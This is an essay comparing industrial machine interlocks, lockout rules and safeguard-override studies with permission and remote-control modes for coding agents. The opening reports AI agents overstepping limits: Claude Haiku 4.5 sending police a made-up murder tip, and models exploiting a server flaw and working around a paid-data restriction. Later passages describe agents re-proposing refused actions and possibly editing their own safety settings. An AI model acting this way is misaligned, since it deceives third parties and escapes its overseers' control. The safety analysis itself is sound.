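The other incident would have been easier for a human approver to catch. On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 used a form on a Philadelphia police website to submit a tip about an unsolved murder. "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area," it wrote, though the site gave no description. Anthropic had asked the model to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. The instructions prohibited logging in, making purchases and entering personal data, but not submitting forms, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide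 Tip* (2026). The website marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it, and the police learned about it only when Anthropic told them in October, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

Almost anyone who read that message before the agent sent it would have refused to approve it. The best argument for human approval is that a person can object to something nobody thought to forbid. But the test was automated, and adding a reviewer would have meant paying someone to read a long series of mostly harmless form entries. After fifty of them, the reviewer might have become less attentive and approved the tip too.

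Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes other cases, including models that exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server and models that worked around a restriction to reach data that required a fee. The company judged the real-world impact minimal. It calls most of the behaviour "persistence", meaning that Claude worked around an obstacle instead of stopping. Persistence also makes approval harder, because an agent may respond to a refusal by proposing the same action in another form, which the approver then has to recognise.

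Barring remote control would not have prevented either incident, because the agents were carrying out tasks their own developers had set. Anthropic's response was closer to containment. It turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

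## How industrial machines separate local, remote and automatic control

An interlock between autonomy and remote access would be new for coding agents, but factories have used comparable rules for decades. OSHA (1987), the US workplace-safety agency, passed on a recommended speed limit for robots while someone is programming them. This long history provides evidence of what such rules achieve and how often people get around them.

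### The key on a controller

A programmable logic controller, or PLC, is a small industrial computer that reads sensors and switches pumps, valves and motors according to a stored program. Engineers write the program on an ordinary computer and send it to the controller over a network. On many controllers, a physical key on the front determines whether they can send it.

The key on the ControlLogix controller, made by the American company Rockwell Automation, has three positions. The company's *Controller Operation Modes* lists what an engineer can change over the network in each position.

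| Key position | Does the program control the machine? | Can a network user change the program? | Can a network user change the mode? |
|---|---|---|---|
| RUN | Yes | No | No |
| REM (remote) | Yes, unless a network user selects Remote Program or Remote Test | Yes | Yes |
| PROG (program) | No | Yes | No |

With the controller's key switch in RUN, the machine works by itself and nobody can change its program over the network. In PROG, an engineer can load a new program from her desk, but to run it she has to walk to the cabinet and turn the key. Some people want a similar rule for coding agents, under which an agent could act without approval or take remote instructions, but not both at once.

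In the REM position, the engineer can edit the program while the machine is running, or stop it, load a different program and start it again, all from her desk. Rockwell warns that careless edits in this position can injure people. Rockwell Automation's *Change the Operation Mode* advises owners to leave the switch in RUN with the key removed during normal operation, and to use REM and PROG only for setup, maintenance and program changes.

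MITRE's *Operating Mode Restriction* is more permissive and accepts either run or remote for normal operation, as long as the plant has a procedure for managing the key. Many plants would want the remote option, probably for convenience. An engineer who has to update forty controllers and needs ten minutes to reach each cabinet would take nearly seven hours to turn the keys.

Even in RUN mode, a controller exchanges data with other controllers. Suppose its program gets the target level for a tank from another machine. An intruder who controls that machine can overfill the tank by sending a false target, without changing the program. Prompt injection is similar in that it misdirects an AI agent through the data it reads, without changing the agent's program.

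Rockwell also tells owners not to use PROG as an emergency stop. When the program stops, the controller sets its outputs to values that an engineer chose in advance. This could suddenly open or close a valve, which may be dangerous. Switching a coding agent to Manual mode partway through a task may not be a safe way to stop it either.

### One person in charge of a robot

The rules for robots also cover who may start a movement. A draft of ISO 10218, the international safety standard for industrial robots, defined a "single point of control", meaning that only one source can start the robot moving and no other source can override it (ISO (2020)). The draft put this under general controls, but the current edition lists it among the robot's safety functions (ISO (2025)). The draft defined a safety function as one whose failure can immediately increase the risk, so the change suggests that the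 standard now treats competing controllers as a danger in themselves.

The definition restricts starting a machine but not stopping it. NIST, the US standards agency, says in a machine-safety guide that the selected control mode has priority over all others except the emergency stop. Every teach pendant, the hand-held unit for programming a robot, must have an emergency-stop button, even if it is wireless, according to *Industrial robots*, a guide from DGUV, Germany's statutory accident insurers. Several people can therefore stop a robot that only one of them can start. This supports letting more people stop an agent than instruct it.

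The Danish company Universal Robots applies the rule through two modes, local and remote control. Its *PolyScope X Software Handbook* (2026) explains that in local control the robot rejects commands from the network, including requests to power on, release the brakes or run a program. In remote control, a person at the pendant can see what the robot is doing but can't move it or load a program. On the company's E-series robots, the owner also has to enable remote control in the settings before anyone can select it, according to *Operation modes*, part of the documentation for ROS, a widely used set of robot software.

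Copilot CLI accepts answers from both the terminal and the phone, whereas MinusX allows one controller at a time, which is closer to the robot rule. If Claude Code had a single point of control, a developer at her desk could select "local", and a thief with her phone could not instruct the agent. The rule would not help her at night, because she would have selected "remote" before going to bed and the thief would have the only working controls.

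### Slow, supervised movement

Robot standards let a person work within reach of a live arm only under strict conditions. The table combines the modes that DGUV describes with the local and remote settings on a Universal Robots arm.

| Mode | Who can start a movement | Speed | What protects people nearby |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual, reduced speed | The person holding the pendant | Up to 250 mm a second | Slow speed and an enabling switch |
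| Manual, high speed | The person holding the pendant | Up to full speed | An enabling switch and space to stand clear |
| Automatic, local control | The person at the pendant | Full speed | A fence or other safeguard, or limits on the arm's force |
| Automatic, remote control | A network user | Full speed | A fence or other safeguard, or limits on the arm's force |

An arm moving at 250 mm a second takes two seconds to cover half a metre, which gives the programmer a chance to step back or stop it. She also has to hold the enabling switch in its middle position. The robot stops if she lets go. It also stops if she squeezes harder, because a frightened person may clench her hand instead of opening it. If she then relaxes her grip to the middle position, the robot must stay still. The switch alone must never start a movement, so she has to use a second control to move the robot.

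The robot programmer doesn't approve each movement, but she can stop any of them by opening her hand. A person who answers an approval prompt decides once, and the action then runs to its end. The programmer also has a strong reason to pay attention, because the arm could hit her, whereas the testers who approved 86% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's trial had none of their own files at risk.

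A coding agent could have a reduced speed too. If a program outside the agent's control limited deletions to ten files a minute while a phone was connected, an order to delete ten thousand files would take almost 17 hours, and a developer who stopped it after eight hours would still have most of the files. The limit would need an exception for temporary files, because coding tools create and delete thousands of them during ordinary work. It would not stop a single command from destroying a whole database.

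### Remote control behind a fence

Universal Robots allows remote control only in automatic mode, a combination that a coding-agent interlock would forbid. The remote user can load programs and send new movement commands straight to the controller, so she isn't limited to starting a job that someone else has checked.

The rule exists to protect people near the arm. A remote user may not know whether somebody has a hand in the gripper, so the robot has to be in automatic mode, which keeps people away. In that mode, Universal Robots bars anyone from the space around the robot unless a safeguard protects them or tests have shown that the arm can't hit hard enough to injure. The robot can act autonomously and have a remote user at the same time because the danger is confined to the space around it.

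For a coding agent, the closest equivalent of the fence is a sandbox. Compared with the controller key, robot practice therefore gives weaker support to a general ban and stronger support to the proposal that Claude Code should allow bypass mode and Remote Control together only inside a sandbox it recognises.

When someone switches a Universal Robots robot from remote to local control, it returns to manual mode, so the person who has just walked up to it doesn't take over a machine running at full speed. Claude Code could likewise leave bypass mode when the developer sat down at the keyboard, if she wanted to review the overnight work before letting the agent continue. However, a robot that loses power in remote control starts up in remote control again. Codex similarly keeps remote access on after a restart.

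Robots also rely partly on software for this protection. A program on the network can change a Universal Robots arm's mode unless the owner has installed a separate selector switch, which then sets the mode. DGUV's guide calls for a lockable switch whose key the operator can remove in any position. It accepts an access code instead if the code is equally safe, and it tells designers to consider how people might bypass either.

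### Keeping a machine switched off

Before a maintenance worker reaches into a machine, she switches off its power, fastens her own padlock to the switch and keeps the key. This is called lockout, and OSHA has a separate rule for it, 29 CFR 1910.147. Nobody can restart the machine, from beside it or from a control desk, until she removes the lock.

OSHA describes an accident in which a worker was servicing an assembly robot when a colleague accidentally turned on the power, and the arm struck the first worker's hand. The possible causes OSHA lists include missing or incorrect lockout and a power switch that was too easy to reach. In another case, a worker cleaned a dirty sensor while the robot was in automatic mode. The clean sensor signalled that the way was clear, and the robot resumed its program and hit the worker.

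Something much the same as the second accident could happen during the developer's overnight job. Suppose the agent is waiting for a test database that has crashed. A colleague logs in, gets the database running and starts repairing its tables by hand. The agent detects that the database is back and resumes its own changes to the same tables. Their changes can conflict even though nobody broke in and both were doing their jobs.

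A remote stop button wouldn't fully protect the colleague, because the developer could wake up, see that her agent had stopped and restart it. He needs a way to keep it stopped until he has finished. If he could suspend the agent's database credential and only he could restore it, the suspension would work something like a padlock. A message asking the agent to stay away from the database would be weaker, since the agent might ignore it and the developer could override it without knowing why he had sent it.

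OSHA cites studies from Sweden and Japan in which many robot accidents happened during programming, testing, adjustment and repair rather than normal operation. At those times people were close to the machine and its behaviour was less familiar to them. An agent may likewise be most dangerous when somebody who is only partly informed changes what it is doing, as with the two o'clock message. This is a guess, because nobody has published comparable accident studies for coding agents.

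### Triton and the key in the wrong position

In 2017, attackers used malware known as Triton or TRISIS to try to reprogram Schneider Electric's Triconex safety controllers at a Saudi petrochemical plant. The controllers had key switches. With the keys in the program position, they accepted new files from an engineer's computer, which the attackers had already taken over. The industrial security company Dragos writes in *Value of PLC Key Switch Monitoring to Keep Critical Systems More Secure* that the malware could reach the controllers because somebody had left the keys in that position, and that the attack would have failed with the keys in the run position.

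The plant therefore had a key-operated interlock that could have stopped one of the most serious attacks on an industrial safety system, but the key was in the wrong position. Dragos adds that before the attack, few people outside the specialist teams that maintained the controllers knew or thought much about the key's position. Operators had little reason to check it, because the controllers still worked with the key in that position.

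After the attack, security advice focused on making the key's position visible. MITRE's *Operating Mode Monitoring* recommends an alarm when a controller enters a programming mode. The controller can often trigger this alarm itself, because its program can read the key's position. Efficient Plant's *Security Resides in PLC Run Mode* reports that the ISA Global Cybersecurity Alliance, an industry group, tells plants to keep controllers in run mode and alert the operators if one isn't. A copy of the group's advice at Instrumentation Tools adds that the operator's screen should repeat the alert towards the end of the shift, so that a controller isn't left out of run mode overnight after the day's maintenance.

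Claude Code could warn the developer at bedtime, her equivalent of the end of a shift, that the session on her laptop is in bypass mode with a phone connected. The warning would have to come from the laptop, because Anthropic's servers don't have information on when a session is in that mode.

The key's run position doesn't stop every attack. Dragos' *Ethernet Vulnerabilities in Safety Instrumented Systems (SIS)* (2020) described defects in the module that connects Triconex controllers to a network. An attacker could exploit them with the key in run, either to disable the safety system or to prepare a later attack on its program. The module had to read network messages before anything could reject them, so an attacker could exploit a flaw in that step whatever the key's position. A remote brake for an agent has the same weakness, and the dedicated stop program, which reads only a signed "yes",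 would reduce it.

### Passwords in place of keys

Some controllers have no physical switch. For these, the industry group advises restricting changes with software, for example by requiring a password to read or write the program. Attacks on American water utilities in late 2023 showed that a password gives little protection if nobody changes it.

The Israeli company Unitronics made the affected controllers. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, concluded in *Exploitation of Unitronics PLCs used in Water and Wastewater Systems* (2023) that the attackers had probably got in through weak passwords and exposure to the internet. It told utilities to check that the default password, "1111", was not in use and to require a second login step for remote access. On 1 December, CISA and its partners attributed the attacks to a group linked to Iran's Revolutionary Guards. *IRGC-Affiliated Cyber Actors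 Exploit PLCs in Multiple Sectors* (2023) reports that the break-ins began no later than 22 November and had victims in several states. The attackers left an image on the controllers' screens declaring all Israeli-made equipment a target.

These attackers needed far less skill than the ones who wrote Triton. The four-digit password had only 10,000 possible values, and it was the factory setting, so they could try it first. Manufacturers could design controllers to reject the default password, much as OpenClaw's gateway now rejects example tokens.

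The Unitronics attacks are better evidence than the counts of exposed agents in one respect, because they were confirmed break-ins, which the agencies traced to a particular group, at utilities that people depend on for drinking water. They also show that a low rate of past attacks is little reassurance. The attackers chose the controllers for the maker's nationality, so a war that had nothing to do with the utilities raised their risk within weeks. An owner who estimated her yearly chance of an intruder from the previous year's record would have put it far too low.

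WaterISAC, which shares security information among water utilities, advised its members to find and secure every controller exposed to the internet, whoever made it. It advised going back to running the plant by hand only if they couldn't make remote access secure. The expected-loss figures for coding agents also support securing remote access first, because cutting off the phone reduces expected loss far less once the login is strong.

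### How often people override safeguards

Even a well-designed interlock fails if its owner overrides it. Safety engineers call this "defeating" a safeguard, and it can be as simple as attaching a spare magnet to a door switch so the machine runs with its door open. Germany's accident insurers have studied the practice twice.

For the earlier study, Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues questioned about a thousand safety experts and examined about 200 machines (*Bypassing of protective devices on machinery*, 2006). According to DGUV, the experts estimated that people had overridden safeguards, permanently or temporarily, on at least 37% of stationary industrial machines. KANBrief's *Machine safety* (2012), from a German body concerned with safety standards, applies the 37% to protective devices instead of machines, so the two accounts differ on what the number measures.

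The later survey ran from 2020 to 2022 and had 839 respondents, most of them safety professionals. They estimated that a safeguard was overridden on 27.2% of machines in their companies, temporarily on 17.2% and permanently on 10%, according to DGUV's *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards*.

| Companies in the later survey | Machines with an overridden safeguard |
|---|---|
| All | 27.2% |
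| Wood and metal industries | 39.6% |
| Energy, textile, electrical and media products | 23.6% |
| Raw materials and chemicals | 22.4% |
| Fewer than 50 employees | 37.1% |
| 250 employees or more | 23.1% |
| Managers tolerate overrides | 33% |
| Managers don't tolerate them | 22.9% |

The drop from 37% to 27% may not mean that overrides have become rarer, although 57% of the respondents thought they had over the previous decade. DGUV now describes the earlier study as one of metalworking machines, and the later figure for wood and metal companies is 39.6%. If that is the right comparison, the rate has not fallen. Both numbers are also estimates by people who volunteered to answer, many of whom DGUV found through safety fairs, seminars and social media. People who follow a safety magazine may work for unusually careful companies or be unusually good at spotting overrides.

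The harm is easier to establish than the trend. Of the respondents, 25.7% knew of an accident that an override had caused in a company they worked for or supervised. EUROGIP's *GERMANY* (2022), from a French organisation that follows workplace risks in Europe, gives an estimate of about 10,000 injuries a year in Germany, some of them fatal.

### Why they do it

People override safeguards mostly for practical reasons. Respondents said the tasks that most often lead to overrides are troubleshooting and clearing faults (named by 63.3%), setting up and adjusting (52.1%), and repair (51.1%). A worker doing these jobs often has to watch the machine move from close by, but with the door closed she can't see the fault or the machine won't run. According to KANBrief, manufacturers have often provided no safe way to do these tasks, on new machines as well as old ones.

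The developer's message at two in the morning was also an attempt to clear a fault. If an interlock blocked it, she would have the same motive to bypass the interlock as the worker with the spare magnet, and she could do it with an SSH client on her phone. A robot's reduced-speed mode is meant to remove that motive by giving the worker a permitted way to stand near a moving arm. A coding agent could have a similar mode for remote troubleshooting. The owner could tell it to skip a task or try another approach, but a program outside the agent would block deletions, pushes and new network connections until she returned to her desk.

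Managers and manufacturers can make overrides seem normal. About half of the respondents (50.7%) knew of a case in which a superior was aware of an override. Where managers tolerated the practice, 36.8% reported an accident from it, compared with 17.9% elsewhere. That difference doesn't prove that tolerance causes accidents, because companies with more awkward machines might have more of both. Manufacturers' staff had overridden a safeguard during installation or servicing in the experience of 21.3% of respondents, and some makers delivered machines with a device for defeating the switch. GitHub similarly makes full permissions seem normal by recommending them in a menu when a user enters autopilot.

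An interlock for agents would be much weaker if owners overrode it at the rates in the German survey. On the made-up figures, cutting off the phone reduces the yearly loss from intruders in bypass mode from $475 to $24. If 27.2% of owners overrode the interlock, the average yearly loss would be $147, or $69 if only the 10% with permanent overrides counted. Both are higher than the $48 loss with a stronger login and no interlock. The interlock would do better than the login only if fewer than about one owner in nineteen overrode it.

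Owners can also remove a login requirement, as the people who put OpenClaw on the internet without a token did. People could override interlocks on agents more or less often than they do on machines. Overriding a door switch takes a tool and a few minutes, and a colleague may notice. A developer could override a software interlock by copying one line from a forum post, and nobody would see it. But an employer could lock the setting centrally on every laptop, which no factory can do with its door switches.

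A permanent override is especially dangerous because, as DGUV points out, it also affects people who don't know about it. A forgotten setting in a developer's configuration file carries a similar risk.

### Overrides with a time limit

Some machines allow an override but make it expire. DGUV's guide gives the example of moving a teach pendant from one robot to another. The pendant's emergency-stop button is part of a circuit that runs through its plug, so unplugging it halts the whole installation unless the operator overrides that part of the circuit during the move. The guide suggests a timer that ends the override after several minutes, because a push-button might stick or somebody might jam it down for convenience. According to DGUV, the relevant standards at the time didn't specify how to design such a circuit.

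High speed in manual mode also expires. If the operator hasn't pressed the enabling switch for five minutes, the robot returns to its reduced speed limit, and she has to select high speed again. Otherwise, if she were called away, the next person to pick up the pendant would expect a slow robot and could get a fast one.

Both limits guard against someone forgetting a setting, which is also how an owner can end up with bypass mode and Remote Control on together. A time-limited override might allow the combination for eight hours, show the remaining time on the phone, and then move the session to auto mode. An overnight job would normally finish within that time. Because the override expires, a choice the owner made last spring would no longer leave both on today.

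A time limit alone wouldn't make those eight hours safe. In free-text answers to the German survey, some respondents accepted an override in exceptional cases if the company first assessed the risk and replaced the overridden protection with another. For a coding agent, the replacement could be a sandbox, or a cloud key with read-only access and a spending limit. A company could also require a second employee to authorise the override, though a developer working alone has nobody to ask. Small firms had a higher override rate in the survey, and their managers were more likely to know about overrides and accept them.

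### Ways of stopping

DGUV's guide describes three kinds of stop that designers can choose between under EN 60204-1, the standard for machines' electrical equipment. A category 0 stop cuts the power immediately. A category 1 stop brakes the machine in a controlled way and then cuts the power. A category 2 stop brakes it the same way but leaves the power on.

Repeatedly stopping a machine by cutting its power wears out the brakes. A controlled stop is gentler, but the electronics that perform it might fail during the stop and leave the machine coasting or even accelerating. Designers reduce this risk with a separate timer that cuts the power after a set period whether or not the machine has stopped. A Category 2 stop counts as safe only with extra measures, such as monitoring that the machine stays still.

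The developer has a similar choice between "stop now" and "stop after this step", but the second works only if the step finishes. Machine designers would give the step time to finish but end the program after, say, sixty seconds even if it hadn't. Pausing the agent is equivalent to a category 2 stop. The session keeps its credentials and its place in the work, so either the developer or an intruder can resume it quickly.

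After an emergency stop, releasing the button must not restart the machine. It needs a separate start command. An agent that paused when its phone link failed should probably follow the same rule for deletions and deployments. Otherwise, an unstable link could trigger them when it reconnects, without anyone deciding to continue.

### Remote supervisors in European law

European law will soon cover driverless machines that a person supervises remotely. The EU's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023) replaces the 2006 machinery directive and applies from 20 January 2027, according to The Art of Service's *EU Machinery Regulation (Regulation (EU) 2023/1230)*. EU-OSHA, the EU's workplace-safety agency, says one of the regulation's aims is to deal better with autonomous mobile machines, connected equipment and AI.

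A driverless tractor, for example, must send information and alerts to its supervisor, according to CEMA, which represents makers of farm machinery. The supervisor can stop the tractor, restart it in autonomous mode or bring it to a safe position. HMS Networks, which makes industrial communication equipment, says these requirements are in section 3.2.4 of Annex III.

CEMA's approach is the closest official model for the fourth position on coding agents, because it treats a remote stop as part of making an autonomous machine safe. It allows less than a phone link does, since the actions CEMA lists don't include giving the tractor a new job. A farmer limited to those actions could stop the tractor at a flooded corner of the field but couldn't tell it to skip the corner and do the rest. The developer's message about billing would also fall outside the list.

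A "safe position" for a coding agent might mean saving its unfinished work on a separate branch, closing its database connections and ending the session. The owner could trigger that with one button. Restarting is riskier, because a supervisor elsewhere may not know that a colleague has stopped the agent to repair a database and is still working on it. Lockout prevents a restart in that situation.

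The tractor must also stay within a defined working area, which can be enclosed by a physical boundary. As with the robot behind its fence, the law combines remote supervision with containment.

### Where the comparison fails

A physical key protects a controller because a remote attacker can't turn it. A permission mode is a value in a program, so whoever controls the program can change it. Someone who stole an OpenClaw token could switch off the owner's approvals from anywhere.

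Anthropic could add a physical step, such as requiring a touch on a hardware key plugged into the laptop before a session enters bypass mode. To copy the controller fully, it would also have to protect the software that enforces this check. When the controller's key is in the run position, Rockwell blocks updates to the firmware, the built-in software that operates the controller, so a network user can't replace the code that enforces the key. On an ordinary laptop, an agent in bypass mode runs with the owner's permissions and may be able to remove the touch requirement for later sessions by editing Claude Code's settings or the program itself. An administrator could prevent this by keeping the program and its settings where the owner's account can't change them.

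Machines do not always have a more obvious safe state than software. The ISO draft notes that some equipment is safe only while something controls it continuously. For example, a robot holding a heavy part over a walkway could drop it if the power were cut. A coding agent is easier to stop safely in some ways, because git keeps earlier versions of a project and a database can cancel an unfinished transaction. But the agent can't take back anything that has already left the computer, such as an email or a leaked key.

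A larger difference is that designers built most of these safeguards to prevent accidents, not deliberate misuse. An enabling switch shows that somebody is holding the pendant, but not who. The speed limit protects a careless programmer but would do little to stop a malicious one. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218 adds cybersecurity requirements, but only where cybersecurity affects robot safety. The standard assumes a workplace that excludes the public and admits only working adults, whereas the phone link to a coding agent exists to let someone connect from outside. The 2020 draft also excluded teleoperated arms, so its rules don't cover the robots that depend most on remote control.

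The comparison between industrial robots and AI agents is weakest when it comes to predicting what the machine might do. Before a robot starts work, its manufacturer states how far the arm can reach, and the installer adds the length of the tool and the part it carries. The fence goes outside that distance. An agent in bypass mode can reach anything that the passwords, keys and network connections it finds give it access to, and it may find more during the night. The developer could try to list them all beforehand, but she might miss an access key in an old project folder that opens an account she had forgotten.
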